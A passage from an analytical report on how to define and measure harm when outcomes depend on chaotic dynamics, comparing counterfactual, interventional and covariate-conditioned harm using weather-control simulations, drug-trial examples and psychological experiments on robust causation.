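The agents considered so far have not known enough about the system to exploit it. An agent who knew X(0) to 21 binary digits could eliminate the risk at T = 20. The 21st digit determines which half of the range the final state falls in. If it is 1, the final state will be at least 0.5, and she doesn't need to act. If it is 0, the misfortune has a 2% chance of happening, and a push of 0.4 × 2⁻²⁰ would move the final state to between 0.4 and 0.9, where the misfortune cannot happen. Causing the misfortune for certain takes more knowledge, about 27 digits, because her remaining uncertainty about the final state has to fit within a zone 0.01 wide.

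For this agent, pushing can change the victim's risk. If she aims the push at the danger zone, she raises the risk to 1, and the push counts as a severe harm on either definition. When the 21st digit is 0, doing nothing leaves a 2% risk that she could have removed. If the default is not pushing, this is a failure to help, but on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which considers every alternative, it gives her a blameworthiness of up to 0.02.

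#### Steering the Lorenz system

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, show that such an agent doesn't need near-perfect knowledge. The trajectories of the Lorenz system form two wings, one where x is positive and one where it is negative, and the system moves irregularly between them. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep a simulated system in one wing with small pushes. Their controller had to estimate the system's state by combining its own forecasts with measurements of the three variables, taken every eight time steps, each with a random error of about 1.4. The typical error of the estimate was 0.32.

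The controller ran three slightly different forecasts from each estimate, usually covering about four loops around a wing. If any forecast switched wings, the controller pushed the real system at each of the seven steps before the next measurement. It set the direction of the push using the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials for each size of push, each lasting 8,000 steps, or a little over a hundred loops. A trial succeeded only if the system never left its wing.

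| Size of each push | Compared with the system's own movement in one step | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 124% | 52.5% |

A push of 0.05 almost always worked because it was guided by a forecast, even though it is less than a sixth of the error in the controller's estimate of the state. Bigger pushes did worse, and pushes in random directions were ineffective. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts much shorter than two and a half loops, because it then learned of a switch too late.

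Left alone, the system would be practically certain to switch wings during a trial. If a switch injured somebody and the pushes had no drawbacks, an operator who had this controller and didn't use it would have a blameworthiness of about 0.975. Pushing the system at random would have made almost no difference to anyone's risk.

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) extended the method to a model with 40 variables in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*. The variables represent the weather at points around a circle of latitude. Under the usual conversion of the model's time into days, small differences double about every two days. A run with a small initial disturbance is indistinguishable from an undisturbed run for a month, and after two months the runs look independent. Two months is close to the eight weeks in the window story, though the model is far simpler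 than the atmosphere.

They defined extreme events as the 200 highest peaks in a simulated century, about two a year. When a forecast showed an extreme, the controller pushed the system towards a forecast without one. In preliminary tests, they replaced these pushes with random ones and found the same distribution of states as with no control, so random pushes could not reduce the number of extremes. The random pushes were therefore probability-neutral in this simulation, unlike those chosen using a forecast.

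Neither experiment shows that anyone could steer a real storm. In both, the controller made its forecasts with the same equations that produced the simulated weather, an advantage no meteorologist has. Miyoshi and Sun call their study a small step and stress that any real use would require assessing every possible side effect.

### What the probabilities should take into account

An act's effect on risk depends on the information behind the probabilities, so a definition of harm has to specify that information. It can't rely on the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several bottles of beer, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a certain heart condition, and whose patient then dies. In such cases they would use the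 probabilities the agent should have had, which for the doctor are those he would have had after reading the warning.

That is a good standard for blame, but I don't think it works for harm. Suppose nobody has yet discovered the allergy to treatment 2. A doctor who prescribes it to an allergic patient has done nothing wrong given the probabilities she should have assigned, but the drug may kill a patient who would otherwise have recovered. To count this as harm, we have to calculate the probabilities given the patient's allergy, even though nobody knew about it.

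We can see the effect of adding information by calculating the rise in risk separately for each group of cases that the information distinguishes, counting falls as zero, and averaging the results. The information must concern facts that the act doesn't change. Adding information never lowers the average, because dividing a group can only reveal rises in risk that were cancelled by falls elsewhere in the group.

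| Information behind the probabilities | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Push, after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The patient's resistance and allergy, or the first 20 digits of X(0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All the noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0099 |

For the 20% of patients who are allergic, treatment 2 raises the risk of death from 50% to 100%, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When all the noise is included, the figures are the expected harms under Richens and colleagues' measure, and the push counts as harmful again. Only the middle row distinguishes the two treatments without counting the push as harmful.

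The probabilities should therefore take account of facts that someone could in principle have established before the act, to the precision that measurement allows, whether or not the agent knew them. An allergy counts, because a test could reveal it and the result would change the odds. The exact state of the atmosphere doesn't, because no measurement we could make would change the odds of a storm eight weeks later. More facts would count if forecasting improved enough. If a weather centre could one day work out that opening a particular window would bring a branch down on a particular man, opening it would raise his risk and harm him, although someone who opened it without access to the forecast would not be to blame.

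## Harm as a worse distribution of outcomes

Comparing risks works well when there is a single bad outcome to avoid, but many acts change the chances of several outcomes. An antibiotic might make death less likely and a drug-resistant infection more likely. To decide whether it harms patients, we have to weigh one change against the other. Interventional harm is defined by averaging utility over the possible outcomes, so an action harms somebody if her expected utility is lower under the action than under the default.

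Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define it for a patient who takes a treatment. Let a be the treatment, ā the default, U the patient's utility and l the relevant facts about her. The treatment harms her if

E[U | do(a), l] < E[U | do(ā), l]

We can measure harm by the size of the fall. If there are only two outcomes, one good and one bad, this is the same as the risk-only definition.

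The relevant facts are those that somebody measured before the treatment and whose bearing on the choice is known from trials or other evidence. An allergy counts if the doctor tested for it and knows that the drug does allergic patients more harm than good, but not if a test was available and nobody used it. A patient who dies of an undetected allergy to treatment 2 has suffered no interventional harm, because the drug improved her prospects given what was known.

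The push in the doubling example has zero interventional harm for every utility function, because it leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

### Why leave out what would have happened?

A randomised trial estimates both averages in the formula directly. A health service can check later whether average outcomes improved under a new policy. It can't check in the same way whether the policy reduced counterfactual harm, because nobody learns how a particular patient would have fared on the other treatment.

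Sarvet and Stensrud set out the arguments for this approach without endorsing it over the counterfactual one. One argument comes from medical ethics. Doctors accept a new drug as standard treatment once trials show that it is no worse on average than the old one. Some patients may still die on the new drug who would have lived on the old one, but a doctor who prescribes it has taken due care. If taking due care is enough to satisfy the maxim "first, do no harm", then "harm" there can't mean counterfactual harm. The argument shows that the doctor isn't negligent, but patients can be harmed without negligence. In an example from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, a doctor follows the guidelines and causes a rare allergic reaction.

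A stronger argument is that giving extra weight to counterfactual harm can lead to more deaths than simply minimizing deaths. Somebody who gives it extra weight in effect chooses the treatment with the lowest death rate, subject to a limit on how many people the treatment may kill who would otherwise have lived. Because the limit can only rule treatments out, it never reduces deaths, and it increases them if it rules out every treatment with the lowest death rate.

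*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives an example in which a drug raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. Suppose it cures 49% of patients, all of whom would otherwise have stayed ill, and prevents the recovery of the 21% who would have got better without it. A doctor who weights each harm three times as heavily as each benefit compares 0.49 with 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 and withholds the drug. Over many such patients, 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anybody could regard this as ethical.

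They also doubt that there is a fact about how a patient would have responded to a treatment she didn't receive. In their view, the idea makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the future. Even then, a doctor doesn't have the information to predict that response, so it can't help the doctor choose a treatment.

The doubling example is deterministic in this way, and an agent who can't measure X(0) precisely enough has no reason to prefer either option. But Dawid and Senn's argument is about choosing a treatment in advance. After a misfortune, we can still ask whether the push left the victim worse off, and the question has an answer even if it could not have guided anyone beforehand.

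### The range of harm that a trial allows

As noted earlier, the two survival rates in a trial limit counterfactual harm even though they don't determine it. To see why, let q be the survival rate under the default, p the rate under the action and s the proportion of people who would survive either way, which the trial doesn't reveal. The action harms everybody who would survive only under the default, so

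counterfactual harm = q − s

The overlap s can't be larger than p or q. It also can't be smaller than p + q − 1, since two groups that make up 80% and 50% of a population must share at least 30% of it. Substituting these limits for s gives

max{0, q − p} ≤ counterfactual harm ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

The lower end is exactly the interventional harm, which is therefore the smallest counterfactual harm that fits the trial data.

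In a chaotic system that has had time to mix, the two outcomes are independent. The overlap is then pq, and the counterfactual harm is q(1 − p). Here are the figures for some earlier examples, treating recovery or staying well as survival:

| | Survival under the default | Survival under the action | Lowest possible harm (interventional harm) | Harm if outcomes are independent | Highest possible harm |
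|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, after 20 steps | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| Chemical leak | 99% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.0297 | 0.03 |
| Dawid and Senn's drug | 21% | 49% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 |
| Treatment 1 or 2 | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The independent value is the highest possible harm multiplied by the larger of q and 1 − p. If the misfortune is rare under the default, q is close to 1, so the independent value is close to the highest possible harm. Interventional and counterfactual harm therefore differ by almost as much as the trial data allow for rare misfortunes in a chaotic system.

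#### Choosing a value within the range

Without a model of the dynamics, someone who wants to limit counterfactual harm has to decide how to handle the range of values it could take. She could guard against the worst case, minimize her maximum regret, or assign probabilities to those values. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that these methods can recommend different treatments however large the trial is, whereas interventional harm requires no such choice.

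A *counterfactual utility* is a score that depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a theorem about when data on each option separately are enough to determine the average score. They are guaranteed to be enough only if the score is a sum of terms that each involve just one potential outcome. When there are two options, a score of this kind always leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility function that ignores the counterfactual. So with two treatments, concern about counterfactual harm can make a distinctive difference only if we know something about the overlap that a trial doesn't reveal. Chaos can provide this knowledge, since it makes the outcomes independent.

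But independence can also lead to strange recommendations. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a choice between two independent games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Choosing the safer game over the other saves 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of players and kills 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 who would have lived. If a life saved counts half as much as a life taken, the benefit is 3/42 and the harm is 5/42, so the rule selects the deadlier game.

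Koch and colleagues reply that the same figures can support a reasonable decision in another setting. Suppose requiring cash bail prevents the rearrest of 6/42 of defendants and causes the rearrest of another 5/42. A judge might release defendants without bail because she thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it.

Her reasoning is plausible if bail causes those rearrests in some stable way, for example because people lose their jobs while they are in jail. If bail only changed which people happened to reoffend, the people in the 5/42 would be like the victims of the push, and accepting more crime for their sake would be much harder to justify.

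### Can averages miss a harm that the data reveal?

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that we can make better decisions about individuals by combining trials with records of people who chose their own treatment. In a later commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article, they object that relying on averages alone can miss a harmful treatment.

Their example has the same rates as Dawid and Senn's. In a trial among men with a deadly disease, 49% survive with a drug and 21% survive without it, so the counterfactual harm could be anything from 0 to 0.21. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug and 30% decline it, and 70% of each group survive.

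Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% of men in total would survive if every man took the drug, so the men who decline it would all die if they took it. Similarly, men who decline the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, which is the total who would survive if nobody took it, so the men who choose the drug would all die without it. Giving every man the drug would therefore kill the 21% who decline it and survive. The counterfactual harm is now exactly 0.21, although the drug still raises the overall survival rate.

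Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that this comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis uses the men's own preferences. If the interventional analysis includes them, the average effects also reveal the harm. Among men who would decline the drug, taking it raises the death rate from 30% to 100%, an interventional harm of 0.7. A doctor can also use this result to identify which men shouldn't take the drug.

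Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two analyses always agree about whether the data show harm. In the counterfactual analysis, the data show harm if the lowest possible value of counterfactual harm is above zero. With trial data alone, this happens exactly when the treatment raises the overall death rate, as the formula for the range already implies. When we add data on people's own choices, it happens exactly when the treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it, among those who would decline it, or in both groups. The result requires that:

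- there are two options and two possible outcomes;
- people who receive a treatment have, on average, the outcomes they would have had if somebody had imposed it on them;
- the trial assigns treatments at random;
- people outside the trial receive the treatment they want;
- people inside and outside the trial have the same mix of preferences and potential outcomes.

Dawid and Senn think the last condition hardly ever holds. They cite TARGET, an arthritis drug trial whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took the same drug.

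Where the conditions do hold, the theorem counters Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm from such data. Both approaches then reach the same conclusion about whether the data prove harm, but the two kinds of harm can still differ when a causal model provides information beyond the data. For example, neither analysis of a trial of the push would find proof of harm, but we know from the dynamics that the push's counterfactual harm is 0.0099.

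### Three treatments that beat each other in a circle

When there are more than two outcomes, choosing the option with less counterfactual harm can produce a cycle, in which A is less harmful than B, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* with hypothetical data on latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet caused active disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

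| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death within a year (rank 1), probability 1/6 | Infection stays latent (rank 4), probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (rank 2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (rank 5), probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multiple drug-resistant infection (rank 3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (rank 6), probability 1/6 |

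Under the definition being tested, a new treatment harms a patient if she does worse on it than she would have on the current one, and benefits her if she does better. The doctor switches if the new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms.

Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who develop a resistant infection and would otherwise have stayed latent. Half of patients develop a resistant infection, and at most 1/6 of all patients could have died without treatment. Strong antibiotics therefore harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and benefit the rest. The same reasoning gives ranges for the other two comparisons:

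- Strong antibiotics beat no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.
- Weak antibiotics beat strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.
- No treatment beats weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients.

A doctor who follows the rule switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

The trial data are consistent with ties in the first two comparisons, but only in extreme cases. Strong antibiotics tie with no treatment only if they would cure every patient who would otherwise have died. Sawant and Stensrud think it more plausible that healthier patients tend to do better on either option. If patients ranked in the same order of health under all three options, each option in the circle would beat the next for exactly 2/3 of patients.

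Sawant and Stensrud don't calculate what happens if the outcomes are independent, as they would be if chaotic events scrambled each patient's fate whenever the treatment changed. The probabilities are then exact:

P(strong beats none) = 1 − (5/6 × 1/2) = 7/12
P(weak beats strong) = 1 − (1/2 × 5/6) = 7/12
P(none beats weak) = 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36

Under chaos there are no ties, so the doctor's preferences among the antibiotics definitely form a circle. Each switch to the next antibiotic benefits 7/12 of patients and harms 5/12, so giving extra weight to harm breaks the circle only if she counts a harm as more than 1.4 times as important as a benefit.

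#### Where the circle comes from

Interventional harm can't produce a circle, because each treatment has a single expected utility. If we use the ranks 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so none is harmful compared with another. If the six outcomes are instead worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are about 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable utilities can produce any order. The definition therefore gives consistent verdicts only after somebody has decided how much worse one outcome is than another.

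The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose and ignores by how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. With only two outcomes, every gain or loss is the same size, and the circle does not arise.

The circular ranking also disappears under Richens and colleagues' measure if harms and benefits have equal weight. Their measure counts the utility each patient loses, and benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, which can't produce a circular ranking. The tuberculosis example is therefore an objection to counting the people harmed, not to every use of counterfactuals.

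Koch and colleagues defend even the counting rule. They argue that the circle appears only if we treat "strong antibiotics" as the same option in both comparisons. To someone who cares what would have happened otherwise, taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is different from taking them instead of weak ones. They prove that preferences over these fuller descriptions can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which rules out circles. If all three treatments are available, they would give each one a single score that takes the other two into account.

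This removes the contradiction, but the ranking depends on how we score the options. Suppose the outcomes are independent and we score each option by how many of the other two it beats on average. No treatment comes first with 1.11, ahead of strong antibiotics with 1 and weak antibiotics with 0.89. If we instead score each option by its chance of giving the patient the best of her three possible outcomes, strong antibiotics come first with 42%, followed by no treatment with 35% and weak antibiotics with 24%.

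The first score also depends on which drugs are available. If weak antibiotics, the lowest-ranked option, were withdrawn, strong antibiotics would rank above no treatment, since they rank higher when the two are compared directly. A doctor using the score would then have to justify changing her advice because an option she already ranked last was gone.

### Deaths that an average cannot tell apart

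Interventional harm doesn't depend on the push because it uses only averages. For the same reason, it is the same for a treatment that kills some patients as for one that fails to save the same number. For the two treatments with equal survival rates, it leaves out the deaths of a tenth of patients.

The difference can be much larger than a tenth. Dawid and Senn's drug raises recovery from 21% to 49%. It could do this by curing 28% of patients and harming nobody, or by curing 49% and preventing the recovery of 21%. In the second case, 210 of every thousand patients would stay ill who would have recovered without the drug. The interventional harm is zero in both cases.

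A defender can reply that the harm will appear once somebody discovers who is at risk, as it does for the men who decline the drug in Mueller and Pearl's example. But then an allergic patient killed by treatment 2 suffers interventional harm only if she dies after the discovery, when a doctor has tested her and still prescribes the drug, even though the drug does the same thing to her body either way.

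## Holding only part of the noise fixed

The allergic patient had her allergy before anybody could test for it, and it meant that treatment 2 would kill her. We can hold such facts fixed, as counterfactual harm does, and average over finer details, as interventional harm does. We hold fixed only the stable facts, meaning those that small disturbances would not change before those facts affect the outcome. For the man in Galway, these include the rot in the tree and his usual route home, but not the exact motion of the air on the morning the woman opened the window.

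Let G be the information that we hold fixed, which may include only facts that the action doesn't change. Let U_a and U_ā be the person's utility under the action and under the default, given the same noise. The harm is

h(G) = E[max{0, E[U_ā − U_a | G]}]

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for risk, but uses utility instead. We find the average loss in each group of cases with the same G, count it as zero if the group gains on average, and then average over the groups. The general formula and the proof below are original to this report, although statisticians have published close equivalents.

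### Why more information never lowers the harm

Let D = U_ā − U_a be the loss in a particular case, and let G′ contain everything in G and something more.

1. We can average in stages, first within the finer groups and then across them, so E[D | G] = E[E[D | G′] | G].
2. The function max{0, d} is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Therefore max{0, E[D | G]} ≤ E[max{0, E[D | G′]} | G].
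3. Averaging both sides over G gives h(G) ≤ h(G′).

For example, suppose an action makes each person in half the population worse off by 0.4 and everyone else better off by 0.4. If G doesn't distinguish the two halves, the average loss is zero and so is the harm. If G does distinguish them, the harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

If G contains no information, the inner expectation is the difference between the two expected utilities, so h(G) is the interventional harm. If G fixes all the noise, D has a definite value in every case, and h(G) is the expected counterfactual harm. Any other choice of G gives a value between these two.

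We can define a benefit b(G) in the same way, with the utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm then equals the change in expected utility whatever G contains, so if adding information to G increases the harm, it increases the benefit by the same amount.

### Harm conditional on covariates

Statisticians call recorded background facts, such as age and medical history, *covariates*. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks how many people a change would make worse off when each outcome is simply good or bad, such as whether an unemployed person finds work within a year. For people with covariates X, let q(X) be the chance of a good outcome under the default and p(X) the chance under the action. Kallus proves that the smallest proportion of people harmed that fits the data is

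E[max{0, q(X) − p(X)}]

This is h(G) with the covariates as the information held fixed. The largest proportion is E[min{q(X), 1 − p(X)}].

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, divide a population into groups by their covariates and prove that a finer division never widens this range. For yes-or-no outcomes, their result includes the one proved above. They also show that two groups are enough to reach the lower end of the range, the people whose prospects the action worsens and everybody else. For treatment 2, these are the patients with the allergy and the patients without it. Dividing them further by age or blood type would not change the harm.

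Kallus treats the lower figure as a minimum that the true harm may exceed. Someone who uses h(G) as a definition treats the lower figure as the whole harm and anything above it as luck. With treatment 2, the two views agree once we know who is allergic. All allergic patients die if treated and all the others survive the disease, so the upper and lower figures are both 0.1. Kallus proves that the two figures are equal only if, in almost every group, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the options. For the push in the doubling example, no stable fact closes the range, which stays at 0 to 0.01.

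Some researchers reduce the range to a single value by assuming that the two outcomes are independent within each group. For the push, this assumption would again give a harm of 0.0099, which the definition was meant to avoid.

A doctor who knows G and gives each patient the option that is better on average for patients with the same G does no harm by this measure. A doctor can therefore cause such harm only by not knowing G or by aiming at something other than the patient's welfare.

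### The push and the two treatments

If we hold fixed the first ten binary digits of X(0) in the doubling example, h(G) is zero after twenty steps, because those digits have no effect on the risk by then.

If we instead hold X(0) fixed exactly, we know what happens without the push, but the push is still equally likely to move the final state anywhere. In 99% of cases, the person would be safe without the push, and it raises the risk from 0 to 1%. In the other 1%, it lowers the risk. The harm is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, the same as the full counterfactual figure. Holding the size of the push fixed but not X(0) gives zero harm, because the variation in X(0) is enough to randomise both outcomes.

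| Binary digits of X(0) held fixed | Harm of the push after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.005 |
| 22 | 0.0075 |
| 26 | 0.0098 |
| All | 0.0099 |

The harm stays at zero when we hold up to twenty digits of the noise fixed, and fixing one more digit restores about half of it. The harm is therefore zero whether the stable facts amount to eight digits or fifteen, so we don't have to decide between them.

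The definition also repairs the comparison of the two treatments when survivors later face a risk r of a fatal accident. With all the noise held fixed, even a sugar pill counted as harmful, because it scrambled who had an accident. If we hold fixed only the patients' robustness, resistance and allergy, the harms are:

| Later accident risk r | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Sugar pill |
|---|---|---|---|
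| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.099 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Treatment 1 and the sugar pill are again harmless, however long the follow-up lasts. The harm of treatment 2 falls as r rises because more of the patients it kills would have died in an accident anyway.

### A drug that kills at random

Suppose a heart disease gives every patient a 10% risk of a fatal arrhythmia. A drug removes this risk but itself stops the heart in 5% of patients. Tiny fluctuations in the body determine who would die with the drug and who would die without it. These two outcomes are independent, and no stable fact about a patient predicts either one.

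The drug halves every patient's risk of death, so h(G) is zero for any stable G. But it kills one patient in twenty, and 90% of those patients would have lived without it. The counterfactual harm is therefore 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

The measure misses a random killing when the same act reduces some other risk to the same people by at least as much. But if a doctor gave the drug to healthy people, h(G) would be 0.05, because the drug would have no benefit to offset its risk.

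A post-mortem might show that the drug stopped a particular patient's heart. Her family, and probably most other people, would then find it hard to accept that the drug had done her no harm, even though a defender could say that it gave every patient better odds.

### Following harm along a path

Richens and colleagues have a second measure, *path-specific harm*, that can count these deaths. It considers only the effects that an action has along chosen routes through the causal graph:

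1. Choose the arrows to include.
2. Infer the noise from what happened, as in an ordinary counterfactual.
3. Change the action to the default, and let the change spread only along the chosen arrows. Wherever an arrow is left out, the variable at its head responds to the actual value of the variable at its tail.
4. Compare the person's utility with what it actually was.

The drug affects survival by two routes, since it can stop the heart and it prevents the arrhythmia. Suppose we include only the first route. For a patient whom the drug killed, removing the drug then removes its effect on her heart but leaves the arrhythmia absent, as it actually was. She survives, so the drug harmed her by 1. The expected harm is 0.05, slightly more than the counterfactual harm, because it includes patients whom the disease would have killed without the drug.

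Path-specific harm is less useful for the push, which affects the outcome along a single chain of states. If we leave out any arrow in the chain, the path-specific harm is zero, even after one step, when the push might move somebody straight into the danger zone. If we include the whole chain, the harm after twenty steps is 0.0099 again. Every arrow represents the same doubling, so there is no obvious place to cut the chain.

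Averaging over fine detail works better if we replace the total loss in the formula for h(G) with the loss along the chosen path. The drug raises every patient's risk from 0 to 5% through its effect on the heart, so the harm along that path is 0.05. The push has only one path, which leaves the risk at 1%, so the harm is zero. This resembles Fenton-Glynn's test for actual causes, which checks for a rise in probability while other variables are held fixed.

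#### Who chooses the paths?

Richens and colleagues use two stories to show that the causal model doesn't determine this choice. In one, Bob has $2, and a thief, Eve, is about to steal both dollars. Alice steals one dollar first, which prevents Eve's theft. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly.

The two stories have the same equations with different labels. In each, Alice's act leaves Bob with the middle of three outcomes and prevents the worst. Most people would say that Alice the thief harmed Bob and Alice the shooter didn't. To match these judgments, Richens and colleagues leave out the effect on Eve in the robbery, which gives a harm of 1, and include it in the shooting, which gives a harm of 0. They say that the question of whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer, because direct harm and total harm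 differ.

They let the practitioner choose the paths and the default action. As guidance, they say that people usually exclude a path when they don't regard what happens along it as a natural consequence of the action. This is reasonable for a thief, but it doesn't help with the window, where the dispute is about whether the man's injury is a natural consequence. Leaving the choice to the practitioner also lets the two sides in a lawsuit ask different questions. The maker of the heart drug could report its total effect on survival, a dead patient's family could report the harm along the path that killed her, and both could calculate correctly.

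### Coarser outcomes and time limits

Another approach is to describe the outcome more coarsely before comparing it with the default. Suppose a hundred people live in the world of the doubling example, each with a separate danger zone of width 0.01. The zones cover the whole interval, so exactly one person always suffers. After twenty steps, the push usually changes who suffers, and the individual counterfactual harms add up to 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99. But if we compare only the number of victims, the push does no harm, because that number is always one.

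This depends on the misfortunes being spread out. If all hundred people share one danger zone, as they might in the path of a storm, either everybody suffers or nobody does. Comparing totals then gives an expected harm of 0.99, the same as adding up the individual harms.

Totals can also hide obvious harms. If a surgeon kills one patient and uses that patient's heart to save another, the number of deaths doesn't change. The measure h(G) avoids this problem because it averages over what might happen to each person instead of adding gains and losses across people.

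A time limit would instead ignore everything that happens after the predictability horizon. This removes the injury in Galway, since eight weeks is well past the horizon for weather. But it also removes the injury from a landmine that somebody buries today and a child steps on in twenty years. Nobody can predict which child it will be, but the mine raises the risk for children who play in that field, and h(G) includes that increase.

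No single limit would suit every system. A tumbling die becomes unpredictable within seconds. Even for weather the limit would be vague. Park notes that small errors multiply quickly but vary greatly in how far they spread to larger scales.

### Sensitive and insensitive causation

The landmine and the window differ in how much the result depends on surrounding details. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim *sensitive* if it is true in the actual circumstances but would not be if they were somewhat different, and *insensitive* if it would remain true under many such changes.

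Woodward takes the idea from David Lewis, who imagines a letter of recommendation that gets somebody a job. The person who would have had the job works elsewhere, and as a result different people meet and marry. One of their descendants eventually dies. He would never have existed without the letter, so his death depends on it. Lewis contrasts this with shooting somebody at point-blank range, where only remarkable circumstances could prevent the death. He suggests that to kill someone is to cause their death insensitively. Woodward says that every audience laughed when he presented the claim that the letter caused the death.

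Woodward distinguishes whether the effect would still follow the act if the background were slightly different from whether the effect would still be absent without the act. He argues that the first matters much more to people. The window case has the same pattern as Lewis's letter. With a slightly different atmosphere, opening the window would almost certainly not have led to the man's injury, but leaving it shut would still almost certainly have left him unhurt. In the doubling example, if we keep the first ten digits of X(0) and redraw the rest, a misfortune follows the push only 1% of the time.

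Woodward says that long causal chains can be quite insensitive, and that the number of steps between cause and effect is not what makes a claim sensitive. This is a further reason to doubt that a time limit would work. He also points out that coarser claims tend to be less sensitive. A rock that hits a bottle will break it in a wide range of conditions, but the exact pattern of fragments depends on the exact throw.

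Harm cannot be defined by insensitivity alone, however. If a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, points it at a stranger and shoots her dead, he has plainly harmed her, even though her death was sensitive to where the cylinder stopped. The measure h(G) gives pulling the trigger an expected harm of 1/6, because it compares her risk of death with what it would otherwise have been and doesn't require the death to be likely.

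Woodward aims to describe how people judge causes, and he accepts that their judgments depend on which changes they consider far-fetched or irrelevant. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a woman who is illiterate because her racist society denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her illiteracy depends on the genes for her skin colour, but on Woodward's account it would be misleading to call it genetic, because the connection would disappear if other people treated her differently. The racism may be as stable as any allergy, so we can't always decide what to hold fixed by separating stable facts from fleeting ones.

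#### Experiments on robust causes

Psychologists have tested whether people give more weight to insensitive causes, which they call *robust*. The first experiment in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which a dart throw determined whether a computer rolled one, two or three dice. The player won if the dice totalled at least six. When the total was exactly six, 102 participants rated the player as more responsible for the win, and the throw as more of a cause, if the throw had earned more dice. But extra dice also make winning more likely, so this result doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of probability.

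Their next experiment compared footballers with equal scoring rates. Some curled free kicks around a wall of defenders, and others shot straight at the wall and relied on a gap opening. Participants gave more credit for the curled goals in all three versions (n = 22, 20 and 46), although the difference in the second could easily have been chance (p = 0.095). Participants may also have been rewarding skill.

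To control for skill, Grinfeld and colleagues told participants about candidates for an exam on one of two topics, with a computer picking the topic at random. Without studying, a candidate has a 30% chance of passing. Studying both topics for three days raises this to 50% whichever topic comes up. Studying only one topic for three days raises it to 70% if that topic comes up and leaves it at 30% otherwise. Both strategies give an average chance of 50%, but studying both topics is more robust. Other candidates studied for five days, and the two strategies again had equal averages. Participants knew which topic had come up.

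| Average rating, out of 100 | Candidate studied both topics | Candidate studied one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for passing (20 participants) | 69.8 | 52.8 |
| Studying as a cause of passing (30 participants) | 63.6 | 76.4 |
| Responsibility for failing (30 participants) | 46.9 | 67.2 |
| Studying as a cause of failing (30 participants) | 36.6 | 67.2 |

The candidates who studied one topic passed or failed depending on whether they had picked the right one. Judgments from another 30 participants confirmed that people hold the robust candidates more responsible for passing.

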